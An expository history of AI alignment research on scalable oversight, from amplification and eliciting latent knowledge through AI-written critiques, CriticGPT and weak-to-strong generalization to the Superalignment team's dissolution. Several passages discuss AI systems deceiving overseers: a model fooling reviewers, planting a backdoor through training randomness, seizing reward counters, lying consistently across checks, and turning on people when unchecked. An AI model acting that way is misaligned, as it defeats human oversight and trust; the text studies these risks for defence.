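The paper lists Jan Leike and Paul Christiano as managers of the team, but Christiano had left OpenAI in early 2021, before the paper appeared that September. His two co-authors on the debate proposal had already left. Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind around the time of the physics debates in the second half of 2019. Dario Amodei left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees in 2021.

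When Beth Barnes spoke to Filan in April 2021, she was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate. She said Christiano was starting his own research organisation, which became the Alignment Research Center. William Saunders, who had led Ought's machine learning projects, joined OpenAI and became the first author of its 2022 paper on AI-written critiques.

### Christiano's account of his change of mind

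In a 2021 online discussion, a reader asked Christiano what had persuaded him to look for a different algorithm. He replied that he considers any story about how a method might fail plausible until someone shows that it is not, and that he had probably always been able to tell such a story about amplification. Even so, until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. He did not attribute this change to an experiment or a single moment.

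OpenAI published the amplification paper in October 2018, so its experiments tested a method that Christiano already considered incomplete. The experiments succeeded but did not address his doubts about how amplification could use what a model learns from data.

He traced these doubts to the problem of translation, which he remembered discussing at a workshop in about 2016. He thought then that a tree of people might do the learning itself, by dividing a huge collection of French sentences in half, dividing the halves again, looking for patterns in each part, and combining the findings. To justify a translation, the system would need all those intermediate findings. A model could not memorise so many, and working them out again for every question would take too much computation. He came to think that amplification could at best provide an "enlightened prior", a well-considered starting point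 that the system would then update on evidence.

Obfuscated arguments were a further problem, because they suggested that amplification and debate would probably fail with very large trees even if a model could memorise the trees. Christiano thought he should have foreseen this, but so many parts of the proposal might have been broken that he couldn't give each one enough attention. He had discussed his doubts mostly with Irving, who was never as worried. Christiano wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, while Irving wanted one that was good enough in practice.

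Christiano had turned to applied work in 2016 because he wanted to help get it going, and he said this was a large part of why his views then changed more slowly. He said he was returning to theory for a variety of reasons, and not because he had concluded that the algorithms weren't ready. By his account, he had thought for about three years that they needed more work and had continued with applied work anyway, so that belief alone cannot explain why he left when he did. He knew many people who considered both the move to applied work and the return to theory unreasonable.

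This is Christiano's recollection from years later. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to amplification and inventing a new algorithm, so on his account it is hard to say whether he abandoned the method or kept revising it.

### What a model knows but people cannot check

Christiano's questions begin with what he called inaccessible information, which a model has but people can neither check directly nor infer from things they can check. For example, a model trained on data from millions of journeys may be able to predict that a proposed tram line would run almost empty. People can reward it for correctly reporting yesterday's passenger numbers, but not for being right about a line that doesn't exist. If they reward whatever sounds right, the model may learn to give plausible answers instead of accurate ones.

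Debate doesn't easily bring out such knowledge. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who defends an answer with a rule of thumb that worked on all the training data. The judge would have to go through the data to check this, and then go through it again for the next rule.

Imitative generalization is a proposal for using this kind of knowledge. Instead of training a model directly on the data, researchers search for a set of notes *z* that would help people make good predictions:

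$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. The second measures how well a person using the notes can predict each known outcome *y* from the facts *x*, such as the ridership of an existing tram line from its route and fares. Suppose there are 100 lines. People using one set of notes give each actual outcome a probability of 90%, and people using another set give it 80%. The first set scores higher unless people consider the second about 130,000 times as plausible.

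People then use the winning notes to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. The model applies past experience to new cases as a well-informed person would, whereas a model trained only on the data might do so in a way nobody would endorse. Notes containing everything a large model knows would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would still need amplification or debate to judge and use them. Christiano considered the approach a significant simplification of his earlier ideas for handling the problem, but not a final solution.

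The Alignment Research Center published its version of the problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in December 2021. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know this, but the owners would see nothing wrong. The robot hand in OpenAI's 2017 experiment was similarly misleading, because it only appeared to grasp the object.

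The owners could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where they know the truth. It might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. These strategies give different answers only when the camera misleads the person. People cannot label those cases correctly, so adding more cases that they can label correctly does not separate the two strategies.

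## AI-written critiques and OpenAI's 2022 plan

Christiano's new organisation studied knowledge that people cannot check, while OpenAI trained models to help people evaluate more than they could alone. Jan Leike had led DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modelling before he joined OpenAI. By August 2022, recursive reward modelling was OpenAI's main approach to tasks that people cannot judge without help.

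### Judging finished work

In recursive reward modelling, each generation of AI assistants helps people judge the work of the next. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel means reading all of it, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do or judge it.

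Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification, because people use AI help to train the next AI. But the new model learns something different from the one in OpenAI's 2018 experiments, which copied answers that a team had put together from subanswers. In recursive reward modelling, the model can produce a transit plan by any method, and people judge only the finished plan. Nobody has to explain in small steps how to design a bus network, so this approach can work even when a task takes a flash of insight, as long as people can recognise a good result.

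People still have to split up the evaluation, and the parts must cover everything that matters. If no assistant looks at the outer suburbs, training won't push the model to serve them. Leike and colleagues suggested having one assistant propose what to check and another point out omissions. They left open whether errors accumulate. A slightly faulty assistant could lead people to train a worse one.

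### Training a model to criticise summaries

OpenAI tested the first step of this scheme with critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise what a text says about one topic and to find flaws in such summaries. One example concerns the setting of a story about a king named Steve. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it is the video game Minecraft.

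The models learned by behavioural cloning, which means imitating human examples. Hired labelers wrote about 15,000 critiques for them to imitate. Each model also learned to write and revise summaries, predict whether a person would find a flaw in one, and judge whether a critique was helpful. Because one model did all these tasks, the critiques could draw on the same knowledge as the summaries.

In the main experiment, labelers looked for flaws in summaries of texts roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person trying to write a good summary, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six labelers worked on each question, two per summary, and one of each pair received eight critiques from the model. Labelers who received critiques could adopt each one with a click, edit it or ignore it.

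Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the results. These writers knew which flaw they had hidden, and they also judged whether the other critiques were valid.

| | Without help | With eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
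| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the help did not work mainly by persuading people to report false flaws. But even with help, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, and many concerned information that the summary had left out. The task was also easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, so the experiment could not show how well critiques work when the task is too hard for the evaluator.

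Finding more flaws also does not necessarily give a better training signal. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people make the comparisons that RLHF relies on. Critiques written by people improved the comparisons, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance. Measuring it properly would have taken much more labelling, so the researchers switched to counting flaws. They did not train a summariser on the assisted judgments, the next step in recursive reward modelling.

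### How critiques changed with model size

A model that helps people judge other AI systems stays useful only if it keeps up with those systems. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability. Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models' summaries. The flaws that remained were harder to criticise. Even so, the better models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries, so their ability to criticise improved faster than their ability to write summaries that are hard to criticise.

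The researchers saw no strong reason to think this was a general rule. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their best model's critiques were still much less helpful than human critiques.

The larger models, unlike the smaller ones, could also use critiques to revise their own summaries. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the model first wrote several critiques and chose the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and picking the best may have worked even better for a similar amount of computation.

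### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A critic is of limited use if it can tell that a summary is bad but cannot explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, which they called generation, discrimination and critique. Suppose the model writes two summaries of the same text. There are three ways to choose between them:

- **Generation:** take the first summary.
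- **Discrimination:** take the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both, let a person judge how serious each critique is, and take the summary with the less serious one.

People then compare the chosen summary with the first one. Always taking the first gives a tie every time, or a score of 50%. A perfect choice scores 75%, because half the time the first summary is already the better one, which counts as a tie, and half the time the second one wins:

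$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

If discrimination scores higher than critique, the model is detecting something that its critiques do not convey to a person. The researchers found such a gap for summaries, where it did not shrink in larger models, and for a logic puzzle. Critique scored higher on addition problems and reading comprehension, but in those tasks a program with the right answers checked each critique, an advantage that discrimination did not have.

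Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express. This resembles the problem of the diamond in the vault, but researchers can measure it. Less worrying explanations could account for part of the gap. For example, a model might recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries often contain flaws, without having noticed any particular flaw. The measure also excludes some flaws that models detect. Because people decide which summary is better, a flaw that no person would notice counts towards neither score.

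In June 2022, OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority. That December, Leike described the gap as surprisingly small in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Since June, his team had struggled to demonstrate it clearly, even with a code dataset made for that purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew. A small gap on easy summaries does not show how large the gap would be for a transit plan.

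### A critique as the first reply in a debate

A critique corresponds to Bob's first attack on Alice's answer in a debate that stops there, leaving the judge to decide whether the attack succeeds. In the notation used earlier for debate, the writer needs an answer *x* that holds up against every critique *y*. Saunders and colleagues used this analogy to argue that critiques are a natural form of help. In ordinary RLHF, people have to recognise a good answer, while the added critique step only requires them to recognise a good critique.

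Without a rebuttal, a misleading critique can decide the outcome. In the holiday debate, a judge who heard Alice's objection about the passport but not Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that people may not be able to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one. As a next step, they proposed training critics of critics, which would restore the rebuttal.

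The researchers also ran a rough test of a two-step debate. The model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, either by predicting directly whether a person would find a flaw or by writing critiques and using its own helpfulness rating of the best one. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques but seemed to level off below the first. The researchers suspected that valid but petty complaints were getting higher helpfulness ratings than serious ones, and thought that larger models might do better.

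This is far from a decisive negative result, because the test had no rebuttal and no debaters trained to win. But it gave OpenAI a practical reason to start with critiques. Training by debate requires an accurate model of which critiques are good, whereas a person who sees eight critiques can use the good one and ignore the rest.

### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out a three-part plan to train AI with human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate, and train AI to do alignment research. For the second part, OpenAI wanted to use recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification. It called recursive reward modelling its main direction and described no work on the other two under their own names.

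OpenAI's first example of recursive reward modelling was its book summaries, which Wu and colleagues had presented a year earlier as a form of iterated amplification. Both descriptions fit, because the chapter summaries were pieces of a decomposed task and also helped people judge the summary of the whole book. The other examples were the critiques, a model that browsed the web and supplied quotations to support its answers, and a planned set of coding tasks that would be very hard to evaluate without help. In the plan, OpenAI had therefore kept decomposition but moved it from producing answers to judging them, as Ought had done in 2019.

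The third part of the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster than people, who would increasingly spend their time reviewing its work. This was a more modest goal than finding a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became. OpenAI knew of no such solution and thought one would be very hard to find. Under the plan, assisted evaluation would have to work only until AI could help develop something better. The Superalignment team took up this more modest goal in 2023.

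OpenAI listed several ways the plan could fail. AI assistants might magnify their own subtle biases. The hardest part of alignment might have little to do with the training signal. And the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

### Leike's case for evaluation

Leike defended the plan in his December 2022 essay. The critique experiment had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling, because a model no more capable than people had helped them with a task they did not find hard. But he also said the model might have helped because the labelers were not very careful.

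He preferred the method to amplification because, he wrote, most people understood amplification as the version that trains by imitation, which does not use the fact that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. His reason was based on the design of the two methods, and he cited no experiment in which amplification had failed.

Obfuscated arguments did not worry Leike much. In the example with large primes, an AI assistant could explain how the quick test for primes works, and a person could accept its result as evidence. He also considered a harder case, in which a model writes code that relies on a number being prime but can give no evidence that it is. The assistant would point out the missing evidence, and people would throw the code away, whether the model was right or was trying to sneak in a bug.

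Such a rule would waste good work, but Leike thought alignment research could tolerate this because an automated researcher would not have to compete in a market with less careful systems. His reply is strongest when evidence is plainly missing. Barnes and Christiano had worried more about long arguments in which every step seems supported. In those cases, the assistant would have to notice that the support was faulty.

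Leike also argued against relying on a model to generalize from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. He wanted to use generalization to make evaluation less work, but with people still able to check any result step by step. Otherwise they would be "flying blind", unable to tell when generalization had stopped working.

### Whether a helped reviewer can catch a capable model

A commenter in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that evaluation loses its advantage once a system optimises against the evaluator. Training that rewards research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. In his essay, Leike replied that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers could not convince each other of their solutions. But human researchers have not usually been trained over thousands of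 rounds to get past the same reviewer.

In a 2023 online discussion of OpenAI's plans, Leike framed the question as one of offence and defence, asking whether a capable model could slip harmful work, such as malicious code, past a motivated person helped by an equally capable AI. Christiano observed that the safety case for Leike's approach therefore depends on the defenders having the advantage, whereas the case for amplification depends on HCH, the ideal tree of people, reaching good conclusions.

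The defenders have an advantage because people can confirm an error more easily than find it, and their assistant may know everything the attacker knows. But the attacker chooses where to hide the flaw. Leike gave the example of an attacker who controls only the random numbers used in a model's training and uses them to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that can be exploited later. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the training code. Reviewers also can't safely run code that may be malicious, and Leike conceded that it might then be easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw.

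The balance also depends on what happens after an attack fails. If reviewers catch 95% of attacks and the model can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If they shut the model down the first time they catch it, the chance is about 5%. In a small test of this kind in 2022, people played the attackers by writing misleading summaries, and assisted reviewers caught 45% of them.

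Christiano agreed with most of Leike's broad points but was more worried about judging AI by outcomes. Suppose a city rewards an AI for the passenger numbers recorded after its transit plan takes effect. A good transit network would earn a high reward, but a sufficiently capable AI could earn an even higher one by taking control of the passenger counters or the computer that stores the reward. Christiano preferred to have people evaluate proposed actions before anyone carries them out.

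An AI may foresee benefits that its overseers cannot, so if they reject every action they don't understand, a rival system judged by results will outperform theirs. Christiano added that a large difference in performance would be a warning, because it would mean that the AI understands things about the world that its overseers do not.

Christiano did not consider either problem serious at the time, and thought AI might do a lot of useful research before a takeover became a significant risk. He was not sure that he and Leike disagreed, since Leike had also left open how much people can evaluate without trying things out. He expected real systems to mix both kinds of supervision, and hoped OpenAI would measure the risk of a takeover well enough to find the right mix by experiment.

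### CriticGPT

OpenAI returned to critiques in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that finds errors in code. McAleese and colleagues described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers therefore knew of at least one real error in each program, but they could not be sure that an ordinary summary contained one. They also trained the critic with RLHF, whereas the 2022 models had only imitated people.

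Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the error itself. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. This was a substantial advance on 2022, when the critic was clearly worse than people. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Human checking thus partly made up for the missing rebuttal.

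### Weak critics for strong models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a weak model criticise a stronger one, which then revises its answer. The critic may only need to suggest that a condition is missing or that the reasoning is incomplete. It does not have to solve the problem or decide which answer is right. A person supervising a more capable AI would be in a similar position.

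The researchers first tested this without training. In two of the tests, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised one with 14 billion. In the third, on competition mathematics, the critic had 1.7 billion parameters and the stronger model had 8 billion. The last two columns show how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, no critique | 16 attempts, with critique |
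|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The gains on a single attempt were small except in following instructions. In mathematics, the improvement was two more correct answers out of 60. Some of the benefit may also come from the chance to revise, because in the comparison the strong model answered again from scratch instead of revising without a critique. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model still followed instructions correctly in 88.0% of cases over 16 attempts, well above its score without critiques. On the science questions, the model scored slightly lower with this kind of critique than with none.

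Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. A copy of the strong model is given the critique, and the model in training learns to match the copy's word-by-word predictions without being given the critique itself. The process repeats with new critiques as the model changes, and they report that its performance improved over successive rounds.

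The method keeps misleading critiques out of the training data by using only those that are relevant and lead to a correct revision. Checking the revision requires knowing the right answer, which is possible for mathematics competition problems. For a transit plan that nobody can judge, the researchers would need another way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

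## Weak-to-strong generalization and the Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team to pursue OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

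The team's first goal was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI could then run many copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems. Oversight was now one of five lines of work. The team would train the automated researcher using scalable oversight and by studying how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. It would check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

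### What the narrower target required

The Superalignment team needed a method that worked on one kind of AI doing one kind of job, whereas Christiano had wanted one that would work even in the worst case. Leike told AXRP that the tasks could be short, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. A person could then reward a suggestion if it seemed better than anything they would have thought of, without waiting years to see where it led. Leike had also argued in December 2022 that the method could be somewhat inefficient.

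The capability gap was also smaller. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike estimated that the team's methods had to work on models trained with up to about 10,000 times the effective computing power of a human-level model, compared with more than 10 billion times for superintelligence. He called the first figure a rough guess and warned that a model better than people at every part of alignment research might exceed it, because it would be far better than people at some parts.

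But Leike wanted the system to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, far more than people could check in detail. People would have to trust it, so the team had to be able to tell a model that was trying to help from one that only pretended to. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what problems would be left for the automated researcher once people had solved those needed to build it, Leike said he expected it to start by working out how to align its successor, which could then take on harder problems.

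### From spot checks to generalization

Leike had previously planned to avoid relying on generalization by having people, with AI help, check a random sample of everything a model did. If they checked one transit plan in a hundred, chosen at random, the results would show roughly how good the other 99 were. This works only if the unchecked plans resemble the checked ones, and neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar tasks.

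By July 2023 Leike was asking what would become possible if researchers understood that behaviour. He said that Sutskever had often raised the question and that Collin Burns was leading a new group to study it. He later wrote that he probably would not have come up with weak-to-strong generalization himself, but that once Burns proposed it, he and his colleagues quickly saw it was worth pursuing. He used this as an example of evaluation being easier than generation.

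### Three training runs

The group could not test how people would supervise AI more capable than themselves, because no such AI existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. Each experiment had three training runs:

1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to half of the questions, and had it label the other half.
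2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the fully supervised model that the student had covered. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the fully supervised model 90% and the student 84%:

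$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{84-60}{90-60} = 0.8$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the bad labels did no harm. In this example the student still gets 16% of the questions wrong, compared with 10% for the fully supervised model. Researchers can calculate the score only if they have the correct answers, which they would not have for a transit plan that nobody can judge.

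Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student can outperform the labels it learns from because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to indicate which task to perform. For example, a model that can write a transit plan probably has some idea of what makes one good. Even a rater who is often wrong gives higher marks to good plans on average, and this may be enough to point the model to that idea.

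The student might instead learn to predict what the rater would say, as in the problem of the diamond in the vault, and this would fit the labels perfectly. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited training data, a student that learned to match the labels would copy its supervisor exactly, for a PGR of 0. They presented their set-up as a way to study such problems by experiment.

### Results on language, chess and chat

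Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest supervisors. The team tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles, and on predicting the human preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from training on weak labels alone | What helped most |
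|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through intermediate models |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every experiment, but the results were worst on the task that most resembled how companies align chatbots. In chess, larger students recovered less of the performance gap with the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

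For the task of predicting ChatGPT preferences, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. The PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 if they also stopped training when the student was performing best, but they needed the correct answers to identify that point.

They also measured only how accurately the reward model predicted preferences and did not use it to train a chatbot. Leike said the team had not yet studied how easily a policy could exploit such a reward model, which he considered an important question.

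### The confidence loss

On language questions, the best method encouraged the student to trust its own judgment. In ordinary training, the student's target is the weak supervisor's estimate that an answer is correct, written here as *w*. The confidence loss mixes this with the student's own prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no, *s*:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s$$

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75, so the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. Without the confidence loss, training would pull the student's estimate down towards 30%.

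The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is. The cut-off for rounding also moves so that half of the answers in each batch count as yes. This suits data in which half of the answers are correct, but is hard to apply to tasks without a few fixed answers, such as writing a plan.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and did not work on ChatGPT preferences.

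### Bootstrapping

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both build on the idea that each model can help supervise a slightly more capable one. Burns and colleagues tested this idea in chess. They had the weak model train a somewhat larger one, which trained a still larger one, which trained the final student.

Bootstrapping helped here because students had recovered much more of the gap between supervisor and student when it was small. With one big step, accuracy levelled off as students grew, but with three smaller steps it kept rising. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language questions and none on ChatGPT preferences. A wider gap had not clearly lowered the PGR in either case, so there was less to gain from dividing the gap into smaller steps.

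### When students copy mistakes

Whether a student model outperforms its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a rater misjudges 40% of transit plans at random. A model can't predict from a plan whether its label is wrong, so with enough labels it does best by learning what good plans have in common. If the rater instead approves every plan that counts passengers twice, the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn.

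Burns and colleagues confirmed this with sets of artificial labels that were equally accurate. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. When the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, students quickly learned to repeat them. With labels from a real weak model, accuracy often rose and then fell as the student picked up its supervisor's mistakes, sometimes within the first pass through the training data.

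Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging only if it carries over to human mistakes, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that it may not. Their students had no particular reason to know how a small language model goes wrong, whereas future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their errors.

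To see how much imitation could matter, the researchers made it as easy as possible by adding the weak supervisor's answer to each question. The average PGR on language questions fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a future model would have to predict a rater's opinion instead of reading it in the question. Still, the method's success seems to depend heavily on the supervisor being hard for the student to imitate, and the people in the transit example make the kind of systematic mistake that is easiest to learn.

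### Knowledge the student already had

The second weakness Burns and colleagues conceded was that their models had probably seen people perform similar tasks during pretraining. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out, because no human could have written it down for the pretraining data to include.

They made a first attempt to address this with image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student was a newer model that had learned from unlabelled images. It reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model has never seen demonstrated, at least for recognising everyday objects.

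Some of the student models may not have needed the weak labels. In chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no extra training. When Burns presented the work in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an audience member asked whether ignoring the weak labels would be better. Burns answered that asking the model directly was competitive only for the largest models, and that he expected this approach to stop working well in the future.

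Another listener asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as intended without correct answers to check against. Burns had no method yet, but suggested training several models that all fit the available evidence. If they disagreed about new cases, the evidence would not settle how a model generalizes, and people should not trust the result. Agreement would be less informative, since all the models might have learned to imitate the rater.

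The researchers also tried supervision that was always correct but covered only easy problems. They trained models on chess puzzles below various difficulty ratings and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, but on the hardest they did about as well as a model with no extra training, or slightly worse. If people can reliably judge only short bus routes, it is unclear how well a model trained on their judgments would judge a whole network.

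### Leike's "leap of faith"

Leike described weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as complementary. Either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both, since oversight improves the labels and generalization gets more out of them. He proposed several ways to combine them:

- **With recursive reward modelling:** people compare outputs with AI help, and the strongest available model learns a reward model from their comparisons.
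- **With debate:** people judge a set of debates, and a strong model learns from their verdicts how to judge new ones.
- **With decomposition:** AI splits a task until the pieces cannot be split further, and a reward model trained on human judgments evaluates each piece.

In the debate version, a judge's mistakes about a transit plan would not directly affect the debaters' training, because the strong model might learn what the judge was trying to reward. But it might also learn the judge's weaknesses and reward debaters for exploiting them.

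He also relied on a combination of methods in his rough estimate of the gap they had to cover. He guessed that weak-to-strong training alone might cover a factor of 10 in computing power, and that the advantage of evaluating answers over producing them would cover another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would then have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. He based his guess about evaluation partly on OpenAI's earlier work with human raters, whose ability to judge answers had been worth 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than their ability to write them.

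Leike's main reservation was that using generalization on tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith", which he said he was "not a fan" of taking. Researchers might have plenty of evidence that the method works elsewhere, and might verify a few cases at great expense, but they would have to hope it worked on the rest. A superhuman model would probably detect when people were taking this leap, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them.

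He preferred to use generalization as a check. For example, OpenAI could train a model with scalable oversight, then use a reward model trained on weak labels to look for faults in its output. In the AXRP interview, he had suggested that two models trained by different methods could check each other's answers.

Other checks could compare a model's answer with its answers to parts of the question, with its critiques of its own work, or with what researchers find in its internals. A model that passes them all is either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and each further check makes consistent lying harder. That argument is weaker if the checks miss the same errors. For example, two models that learned from the same raters might both approve the double-counted passengers without either lying.

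### Debate as a source of weak labels

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early way of combining debate with weak labels. Two language models with about 7 billion parameters take opposite sides on whether an answer to a science question is correct. Each writes an explanation, then reads the other's and revises its own for a fixed number of rounds. A weak model reads both final explanations and decides whether the answer is correct, and a strong student trains on these decisions.

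Unlike in Leike's version, where the strong model learns to judge debates, the strong model here learns to judge answers, and the debates serve only to give the weak model better evidence. Comparing students trained with and without the debates could show whether combining the two methods works better than weak-to-strong training alone. The design is a limited test of debate itself, because the debaters learn the format from examples in their instructions rather than being trained to win.

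### The end of the team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Kahn's sources said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the company's computing power. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or some other schedule. The same source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

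The sources disagreed about when the shortages of computing power began. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, which lost the one leader with enough influence to secure its computing power. Another said the shortages had existed from the start.

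Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun weeks earlier to move the team's work into its other research teams.

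Neither Leike nor the company mentioned a failed experiment in the statements that Kahn and Axios reported, but the departures broke up the group behind the weak-to-strong paper. By August 2024, at least five of its twelve authors had left OpenAI, including Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, according to Fortune.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he still wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning superhuman AI directly.

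In 2026, Leike, Kirchner and others at Anthropic tested part of that plan on the problem they had studied at OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The copies proposed ideas, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum.

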